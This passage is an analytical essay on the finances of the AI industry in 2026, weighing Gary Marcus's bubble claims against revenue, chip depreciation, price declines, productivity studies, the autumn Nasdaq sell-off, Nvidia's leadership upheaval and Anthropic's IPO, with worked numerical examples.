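In June the technology writer Ed Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, counted about $375 billion that Anthropic had promised to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX. The total has since more than doubled, although part of the increase may come from a wider definition. Zitron argued that Anthropic could pay only by reaching its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029. That target looks easier now than it did in June, because growth of less than 40% a year from the third-quarter rate would be enough to reach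 it.

### OpenAI

Much less is known about OpenAI, which has not published comparable accounts. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than the revenue received over the past year.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Anthropic's accounts imply average annualized revenue of $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, which leaves roughly $32 billion to $54 billion for OpenAI that summer. OpenAI's growth was fast for a business of its size, though much slower than Anthropic's.

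OpenAI's losses are clearly larger than Anthropic's. OpenAI was reportedly burning $3.7 billion a quarter in 2026, while Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. So far, Marcus's argument that competition leaves developers with no profit therefore fits OpenAI better. The difference is also a problem for the argument, because companies selling nearly the same thing at nearly the same cost should have more similar results.

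### Why Nvidia's profit doesn't settle the matter

On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Data centers supplied about 93% of the revenue.

Nvidia records the full revenue from a chip sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips. In the invented example below, a chipmaker sells $100 billion of chips to a data center owner in one year. The chips cost $44 billion to make. The owner expects them to last five years, so it counts $20 billion as that year's expense. Users pay the owner $25 billion that year. The example leaves out power, staff and tax.

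| | Chipmaker | Data center owner | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received | $100 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion from users |
| Cash paid | $44 billion | $100 billion | $44 billion to make the chips |
| Change in cash | $56 billion gain | $75 billion drop | $19 billion drop |
| Reported profit | $56 billion | $5 billion | $61 billion |

Both companies follow accounting rules and report a profit, $61 billion in total, for a year in which together they spent $19 billion more than they took in. The $80 billion difference between those results is the value of the chips that the owner still counts as an asset. If users keep paying $25 billion a year for four more years, the owner recovers its $100 billion and earns another $25 billion, a return of about 8% a year. If new chips make the old ones nearly worthless after three years, the owner loses $25 billion.

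Even the hyperscalers' profits are therefore weak evidence while they are still building. Moneywise reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $130.6 billion in the first three months of 2026, which Marcus called "sheer insanity" and the "greatest capital misallocation in history". All four then reported better earnings than Wall Street had expected. But if everything they bought lasted five years, that spending would add only about $6.5 billion a quarter to their combined costs, which their other businesses can easily cover.

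Nvidia's results show that wealthy companies will pay far more for its chips than the chips cost to make. But the demand comes from only a few buyers. Zitron notes that three customers supplied 54% of Nvidia's revenue in an earlier quarter, and he thinks they were probably Taiwanese manufacturers building servers for Microsoft, Google and Meta.

### What a 13-fold fall in price does to revenue

Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue growth would have been roughly $600 million higher, so the reduction was about a tenth of that growth and about 3.4% of the third-quarter revenue it would otherwise have had. This is evidence of price competition, but hardly of a ruinous price war.

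This seems hard to reconcile with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. The cost of some scores fell even faster. In January 2025, getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

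The two figures measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the lowest price for an answer of constant quality, but many customers would rather have a better answer. Suppose the best model costs $1 per task this year, and next year a new best model costs $1 while a model as good as the old one costs 8 cents. The average price next year then depends on how many customers choose the new best model.

| Share of tasks on the newest model | Average price per task | Growth in use needed to keep revenue level |
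|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | None |
| 80% | $0.82 | 1.2-fold |
| 50% | $0.54 | 1.9-fold |
| 20% | $0.26 | 3.8-fold |
| None | $0.08 | 13-fold |

Any growth in use raises revenue in the first row of the table, but in the last row use has to grow more than 13-fold before revenue rises. Anthropic's small loss from price cuts suggests that most of its customers were near the top of the table, though the $600 million doesn't count revenue lost from customers who switched to a cheaper model or left for a competitor.

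Marcus's worry about cheap alternatives is, in effect, a prediction that customers will switch to cheaper models. That could happen task by task. A company that summarizes emails gains little from a model that can prove theorems, and once a cheap model summarizes emails well enough, the price of that work can fall permanently. Developers then have to keep finding harder tasks that people will pay for. Fortune quotes Marcus's June op-ed as saying that the developers "are building more or less the same product", which is closest to the truth for easy tasks.

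### What users got for the money

The models have improved a great deal on harder work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, tests AI agents on freelance projects that people were paid to do and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, compared with about 21% each for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

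A model that fails at more than half of its projects can still be worth trying first. On a $200 project, leaving aside the price of using the model, this saves money on average if checking the work costs less than $200 times the model's chance of success. In October 2025 that limit was $5, and hardly anyone can assess a design or an animation for so little. With Fable 5.2 it is about $83. The twofold gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra also suggests that their developers were not selling quite the same product for difficult projects, though such a gap may last only months.

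Studies of programmers, who were among the first heavy users of AI, are less encouraging about what happens after the AI has done its part. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is a good result for quality. The doubling is weaker evidence of increased output, because people under orders to double a number can split their work into smaller pieces.

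According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One likely reason is that writing code is only part of the job. If a team spends 100 days on a release, 36 of them coding, then coding 2.8 times as fast cuts those 36 days to 13. The other 64 days of planning, testing and review don't change, so a release takes 77 days and the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Teams may learn to speed up the other work too. The missing downloads are more worrying, since they suggest that some of the extra software was not worth much to anyone.

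Customers often pay AI developers by the token, so a firm that produces nearly three times as much code may pay nearly three times as much, while its own output grows by 30%. The developers' revenue can then grow faster than the value customers receive, until the customers notice. The decline of tokenmaxxing may have been an early case of this.

### What companies say about their returns

On October 14 Marcus wrote about a new study under a headline saying it remained "very difficult" to find "actual, materially measurable financial impacts" from spending on AI. This was very probably the annual survey that Wharton Human-AI Research, at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research firm GBK Collective had released the day before. They questioned 1,416 managers and employees at large American companies. The main result, according to Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly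 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), was that 80% of the managers reported a positive return on AI, but only 28% reported a strongly positive one.

That is much more optimistic than Marcus's headline, but it doesn't contradict it, because a manager can sincerely believe that AI pays off without being able to find the return in the accounts. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* explains that returns take time to appear in a company's income statement and that measurements of them are often confusing or incomplete. Managers also have some reason to defend what they have bought. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* was the first in its series to compare managers with their junior staff, and it found that 73% of managers thought AI had significantly changed how work was done, compared with 58% of employees.

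Among departments that judged AI by growth, 35% reported strong returns, compared with 13% of those that looked only at efficiency. Wharton and GBK Collective present this as a lesson in how to measure, but departments that were already growing may have been more likely to judge AI by growth.

Other surveys that asked narrower questions had bleaker results. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports that almost no organizations were saving money from AI's effect on productivity, yet 85% planned to spend more. When a worker finishes early, the employer saves money only if it cuts payroll or gives the worker other useful work. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) found that large firms were raising their spending even though they expected to need five to six years to earn it back.

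Whether such a wait is acceptable depends on how long the benefits last. If a firm spends $100 and gets back $18 a year, it recovers its money in about five and a half years. With a 10% cost of capital, ten years of that income are worth $111 today, a modest gain, but six years are worth only $78. AI tools go out of date quickly, so the benefits may not last even six years.

Some firms also appear to be acting on their doubts. Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, reports Torsten Slok's warning that "mainstream corporate America is pulling back" on AI spending and that technology companies had gained nearly all the benefit so far. This seems at odds with Gartner's 85% and Anthropic's 47% growth. The most likely explanation is that a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the spending. A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey is consistent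 with that explanation. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of respondents at large organizations were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller ones stayed at 22%.

In a clearer sign of value, 32% of respondents to the same survey said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI. The customer saves the price of the software and the AI developer earns a little for the tokens, but the software company bears most of the loss. This is a real economic benefit, and close to what Marcus means when he compares AI with airlines.

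### The case against Marcus

Todd's article is the most direct challenge to Marcus, because it compares predictions with what happened. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that before August. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI than most people, was also too cautious. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

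If careful forecasters keep underestimating revenue, a price that looks absurd on their forecasts may be reasonable. In the earlier valuation example, raising the expected growth rate from 20% to 30% a year doubled the value of the company. Anthropic's revenue grew about 1,100% in a year. An investor who rejected it in 2025 because its price was a high multiple of its revenue would have relied on a revenue figure that was out of date within months.

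An optimist can also explain away most of the disappointing evidence. Companies are still learning how to use AI, with models far weaker than those they will have in two years. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in 13 months, so a survey from October 2026 largely reflects experience with tools that developers have since replaced. Anthropic's margin fell because it had too little computing for its customers, which is a better problem than having too few customers. Developers' running costs also fall along with the price of a given level of performance.

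This refutes Marcus's argument of August 2023, when he doubted that revenue would grow a thousandfold from hundreds of millions of dollars. It has already grown a few hundredfold. Todd's results are weaker evidence against his claim that AI is overvalued, because Todd scored revenue and capabilities, and Marcus's argument is mostly about profit. Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Investors who pay trillions for AI companies surely have expectations closer to the leaders' forecasts than to the superforecasters', so the superforecasters' excessive pessimism doesn't show that prices were too low.

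### Too slow to repay the investment

Marcus can accept that AI is improving and still reply that it may improve too slowly to repay what companies have spent on it. Timing matters so much because chips go out of date. A chip that costs $100 and earns $30 a year for five years is worth about $114 at a 10% cost of capital, so its owner gains $14. If AI turns out to be just as useful but customers take two years longer to find a use for the chip, it still goes out of date at the same time, so it earns $30 a year for only three years. It is then worth $62, and the owner loses $38.

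In *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, Peck (2026) puts AI investment at an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railroads, highways or electrification took, and reports that spending was far exceeding revenue. Zitron thinks the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. If he means cumulative revenue, the developers could reach that total by doubling their revenue every year from $100 billion in 2026, since they would earn $200 billion, $400 billion, $800 billion and $1.6 trillion over the next four years. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has recently been growing faster than this, but no company has ever kept doubling its revenue from such a large base.

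Zitron's estimate assumes that companies will go ahead with most of the data centers they had planned, which totaled 190 gigawatts in February. He puts the cost at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but at the $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt that he quotes from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, it would instead be $15 trillion to $19 trillion. If revenue disappoints, companies can easily cancel some of these plans, which would reduce the total they need to earn. They have much less freedom with what they have already built or signed for, so Anthropic's commitments matter more to Marcus's argument than its operating loss.

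## July to December 2026: which AI prices fell, and when

AI share prices fell in two stages in 2026. Through the summer, AI shares fell sharply at different times, but the Nasdaq Composite still rose to a record on October 6. Then most AI shares fell together. In *The Market’s Tanking. Time to Rationally Panic?*, the economist Kotlikoff (2026) puts the Nasdaq's loss between that record and November 20 at 18%.

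In the table below, the figures for Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia come from Marcus. He measured CoreWeave and Nvidia over the six months to mid-November, so both may have fallen further from their actual peaks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports the loss on the PHLX index of chip companies. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) gives the Nasdaq's level on December 4.

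| | Starting point | Later level | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | September 2025 | November 16 | 61% |
| CoreWeave | Mid-May | November 13 | 54% |
| Nvidia | Mid-May | November 13 | 29% |
| SpaceX | $225.64 on June 16 | $153.23 on June 26 | 32% |
| Anthropic | $2 trillion, the valuation people expected in May | $1.3 trillion or $1.7 trillion on November 19, depending on the share count | 35% or 13% |
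| Chip index | End of September | End of November | About 25% |
| Nasdaq Composite | About 27,600 on October 6 | About 22,600 on November 20 | 18% |
| Nasdaq Composite | About 27,600 on October 6 | 24,187 on December 4 | 12% |

By December 4 the Nasdaq had regained almost a third of what it had lost, even though it had just had another bad day.

### The falls before October

Oracle's share price fell first. By Marcus's figures, it dropped 61% in the 14 months after the company's deal with OpenAI, and 35% in the last six of those months. Those figures imply that it had already fallen about 40% by mid-May 2026 (0.39 / 0.65 = 0.60), before SpaceX went public and before Marcus coined the term Fizzle.

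CoreWeave is better evidence for his June claim. On October 22 Marcus published a post about the company, whose shares had dropped more than 50% in six months. The Nasdaq had set its record 16 days earlier. CoreWeave's heavy debts magnify both gains and losses in the value of its business, so debt alone can't explain why its shares halved while the wider market did well. Investors must have become more pessimistic about CoreWeave or about neoclouds in general.

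SpaceX's shares had already dropped by a third in June. According to Rapley's *Did SpaceX puncture the AI bubble?* (2026), they were still more than 25% below their peak on July 13. When SpaceX went public, Rapley had suggested that its shares might indicate where AI shares were going, and that a fall in their price might mean the bubble had burst. The fall would have been a poor guide to timing, because the Nasdaq's record was still almost three months away.

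He also gave a reason American model developers in particular might lose value. On the day SpaceX went public, the US government announced export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It later lifted the controls, but foreign customers had learned that they could lose access, and many began using Chinese models as well. Businesses were also switching to Chinese models to save money, after American developers moved from subscriptions to charging by the token.

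In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after reporting slower growth in search advertising than investors had expected. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, connects the slowdown with Google's AI search features, which drew users away from ordinary search ads and which the company was finding hard to make money from. The fall had its own cause, as the Fizzle predicts, but that cause was AI competing with Google's main business, which would have been a problem even if AI shares had been cheap.

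Most of this was not visible in the Nasdaq. Its October record was only about 2% above its early June high, which Rapley puts at just above 27,000.

### The sell-off of October and November

The index began to slide soon after its record. It was down 8% by November 1, according to *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff, 2026). The Democrats won a sweeping victory in the midterm elections on November 3, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5.

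That was its biggest daily fall since April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 9% and its rival Advanced Micro Devices 17%. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius also fell sharply. Together, the companies in the Nasdaq-100 lost $2.5 trillion of market value, well over twice what SpaceX lost in the ten days after its peak.

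Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a republished Reuters report, gives two reasons for the fall. Investors feared that Democrats would slow data center construction, and they worried about smaller companies already finding it harder to raise money because of higher interest rates and tighter lending. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, thought the governorships mattered most and that "the slowdown of the data center buildout is the real key theme". State governments have a lot of influence over where data centers are built and how they get their power.

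Limits on new data centers could lower a neocloud's share price, even though scarcity could let it charge more for the ones it already owns, because much of that price depends on what it plans to build. Suppose a neocloud owns data centers worth $40 billion, investors expect its planned ones to add $30 billion, and it owes $30 billion. Its shares are worth $40 billion. If new limits raise the value of the existing data centers by 10% but halve the value of the planned ones, the total drops from $70 billion to $59 billion. After subtracting the debt, the shares are worth $29 billion, more than a quarter less than before.

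The election can explain November 5 much better than it explains the whole sell-off. The Nasdaq had lost 8% before the election, and Reuters counted five falls of more than 500 points since mid-October. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* also blames high valuations. These causes reinforce each other, because a hostile governor is more dangerous to a company that must borrow every year to keep building if its lenders are already nervous.

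Marcus can fairly count the financing worries in his favor. An election result is much weaker evidence for him, because a data center's failure to get a permit doesn't show that LLM developers lack a moat. If anything, a shortage of computing power would help the developers that already had long-term contracts for it.

### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

The following week, investors had a new reason to worry about financing when Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and leader for 33 years, had resigned as president, chief executive and board member. secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, dates the resignation to November 11. Colette Kress, chief financial officer since 2013, kept that job and became interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became Nvidia's first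 chair.

The board said it expected customer commitments to continue without interruption. That covered deals Nvidia had already signed, but many customers were hoping for new ones, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Kress would probably make fewer. Marcus wondered whether she would also reduce the stake Nvidia planned to take in Anthropic's IPO, which was a week away.

The market's first reaction was mild. On November 12 Nvidia's shares opened at $151 and had risen to $164.34 by mid-afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Rises 8.8% Despite Jensen Huang Resignation and Board Probe* (2026). CoreWeave rose 11%. Nvidia's 8.8% rise is measured from an opening price that already reflected the news, so it doesn't show that investors welcomed Huang's resignation. But if they had expected Nvidia's financing to stop, CoreWeave's shares should have been among the first to fall.

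The larger fall came over the next six trading days, when the Nasdaq-100 dropped from about 28,300 on November 12 to 25,237.50 on November 20, a loss of almost 11%. On November 20 alone, it fell 4.6% and the S&P 500 fell 3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Stock Market Loses $7.5 Trillion in Worst Streak Since COVID-19* (2026).

Nvidia reported its results on November 17, during the sell-off, and its revenue was higher than analysts had expected. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we've got this'* that Kress told investors "we've got this". The sell-off continued anyway, perhaps because investors could learn little from the results about whether Nvidia's customers could keep paying.

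On Monday, November 23, the board reinstated Huang as chief executive, president and director, according to *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026). He had been gone for less than two weeks. His return removed the main reason to expect fewer deals, but it did not change the higher interest rates or reassure the banks that had become wary of AI loans. The Nasdaq was about 7% higher on December 4 than on the Friday before his return. Relief about Nvidia may have contributed, but shares often recover somewhat after such a steep drop.

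### Anthropic goes public in the middle of it

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and began trading on November 19. It raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, fell below $100 within minutes and closed at just over $97. American share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

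A 17% first-day gain is about normal for an IPO, because banks usually discount the offer price, so it isn't by itself a sign of strong demand. Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close.

Anthropic's value on its first day of trading is hard to determine because news reports imply different share counts. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) uses the closing price, so its $1.3 trillion figure implies about 13.4 billion shares. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) puts the value above $2 trillion at the opening price, which requires at least 17.9 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and lenders have a right to but don't yet own. The table applies both counts to the day's prices.

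| | Price | With 13.4 billion shares | With 17.9 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Opening trade | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| First close | $97.00 | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, compares Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation with the $2 trillion people had originally expected, a shortfall of 35%. If the $2 trillion was based on the larger share count, as valuations before an IPO often are, the shortfall was only 13%. On November 13, Marcus had written that the company would "count themselves lucky" to get $1.5 trillion. Its valuation at the offer price was almost exactly $1.5 trillion using the larger count.

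Even the lower valuation requires a lot of growth. By Damodaran's method, Anthropic would need about $780 billion of annual revenue in ten years to justify a price of $1.3 trillion. The closing price is only a rough guide to what most investors thought, because Anthropic had sold about 980 million shares, or 5 to 7% of the company.

OpenAI's valuation apparently rose during the sell-off. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's CEO Exit Reshapes the AI Trade* (2026), a podcast summary, reports that by November 12 OpenAI had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money. That is 47% more than its March valuation. Between the two valuations, OpenAI lowered its revenue forecast by $20 billion and postponed its IPO until 2027, as Marcus (2026) pointed out in October in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*

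The investors who put in the $15 billion bought little more than 1% of OpenAI, and they may have agreed on the price before the worst of the sell-off or received protection against losses, so the price they paid is weak evidence that OpenAI had become more valuable. It does show that private and public AI prices can move in opposite directions for months, which is consistent with Marcus's June claim.

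### Marcus decides that the bubble has popped

In August, Marcus thought the collapse might come suddenly or as a slow fizzle. On the day of the November 5 sell-off, he wrote that the bubble ["may finally have popped"]. The next morning, in *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?*, Marcus (2026) cited as further bad news a Bank of England study that found, as earlier studies had, that AI was not producing the expected productivity gains.

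He was a little more confident on November 13, in "The great Generative AI unraveling". He listed the six-month falls in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave and wrote that they looked to him like a bubble popping. He admitted that "hypey valuations persisted a *lot* longer than I expected". He thought investors had at last noticed that the economics of generative AI made no sense, but he warned that this "could once again be wrong".

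By November 16 Marcus had dropped most of his caution. In "Game over, man?" he wrote that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble". His two main reasons were that Nvidia was unlikely to keep financing everyone and that LLM developers still had no technical moat. He thought the midterms had also contributed.

Marcus's argument about Nvidia held for only a week, until Huang returned. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, also read too much into the resignation. Marcus quoted him as saying that it was the end of the AI bubble and of Nvidia's long-term prospects. The lack of a moat is a more durable argument, but Marcus had been making it since 2023, so it can't explain why investors would give up in November 2026.

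The figures in his November 13 post also fit his June claim better than his new one. CoreWeave had lost more than half its value by October 22, and most of Oracle's decline since its OpenAI deal came before mid-May. A bubble that pops should produce large losses within a few weeks, but six-month figures mix those losses with earlier ones that had separate causes. Neither this post nor his November 16 post mentions the Fizzle.

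The weeks after November 5 are a better test. The Nasdaq closed that day at 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). It then fell far enough that anyone who sold on Marcus's first post could have bought back at a lower price on November 20. But by December 4 it had recovered to 24,187, only 0.5% below its November 5 close.

Marcus did better with Anthropic's IPO. Before it, he asked whether investors would "simply leap from one fad to another" and admitted he didn't know. On the afternoon of the first trading day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *It doesn’t look Anthropic’s IPO is going to save the tech industry* that tech shares had risen that morning and then had another bad day. The S&P 500 fell 3% the next day, so he was right that the IPO would not end the sell-off.

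### A correction or another dot-com crash

Some economists agreed with Marcus. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission who now teaches at MIT, told CNN "It's already a bubble", according to Landymore. He was worried by the money going into AI infrastructure, which some estimates put at $800 billion a year. Kotlikoff urged his readers to sell, which he compared to leaving a burning house.

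In *The AI Bubble*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) welcomed the falls because he thinks a bubble sends money to the wrong places and does more damage the longer it lasts. He accepted that ordinary people with retirement accounts and pensions would lose money and that a crash could cause a recession. He also thought the shares might partly recover, which they then did.

Other people saw the fall as a correction, which brings prices back to a more sensible level without ruining the industry. In June, Damodaran had forecast a correction for AI companies. In early December the Nasdaq was in a correction by the usual definition, and the chip index had fallen further, into a bear market. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi thought a recession in 2027 was unlikely, putting the chance at 25%.

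The decline was also much smaller than the dot-com crash, and slower at the start. The Nasdaq lost 34% in the five weeks after its peak on March 10, 2000, but took more than six weeks to lose 18% in 2026. The dot-com decline reached about half by the end of 2000 and 78% by the bottom in October 2002, and the index did not return to its 2000 peak until 2015. A 78% fall from the October 2026 record would take the Nasdaq to about 6,100.

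Two months is too short to tell a correction from the beginning of a crash. During the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq rose by more than a third between late May and mid-July 2000 before falling again. The recovery of late November 2026 was much smaller, so it is weak evidence that the decline had ended.

Nvidia's share price was also much lower relative to its profits than Cisco's was in March 2000. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so at $164 it was worth about $4 trillion, or 15 times its latest quarterly profit scaled up to a year. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the internet, traded at well over 100 times its annual profit, so its share price could collapse even while the company kept making money. Nvidia's profits would probably have to fall a long way before its share price could fall as far, and that depends on whether its customers can keep buying chips.

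Prices falling at different times doesn't rule out a general crash, because the same thing happened in the dot-com bubble. Amazon's shares peaked in December 1999, Yahoo's in January 2000 and Cisco's in late March 2000, while Juniper Networks, another maker of network equipment, kept rising until October. Amazon had already lost about a third of its value when the Nasdaq peaked, so an observer in early March 2000 could reasonably have described the falls up to then as a fizzle.
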